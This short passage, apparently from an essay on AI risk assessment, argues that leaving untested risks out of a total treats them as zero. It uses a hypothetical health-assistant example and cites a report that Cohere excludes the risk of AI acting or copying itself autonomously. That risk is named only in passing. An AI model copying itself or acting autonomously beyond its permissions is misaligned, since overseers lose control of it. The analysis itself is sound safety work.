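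If the total risk falls when the company removes a test, the specification is counting untested harms as zero. Suppose the health assistant's report adds 0.5 harms from dosing errors to 0.3 from missed emergencies. Dropping the emergency test should not lower the total to 0.5. Instead, a wide range should replace the 0.3.

Stelling and colleagues report that Cohere excludes the risk of AI acting or copying itself autonomously because it considers studies of the likelihood methodologically immature. Weak evidence is a reason to distrust a particular estimate, but excluding the risk affects a decision the same way as estimating it at zero.
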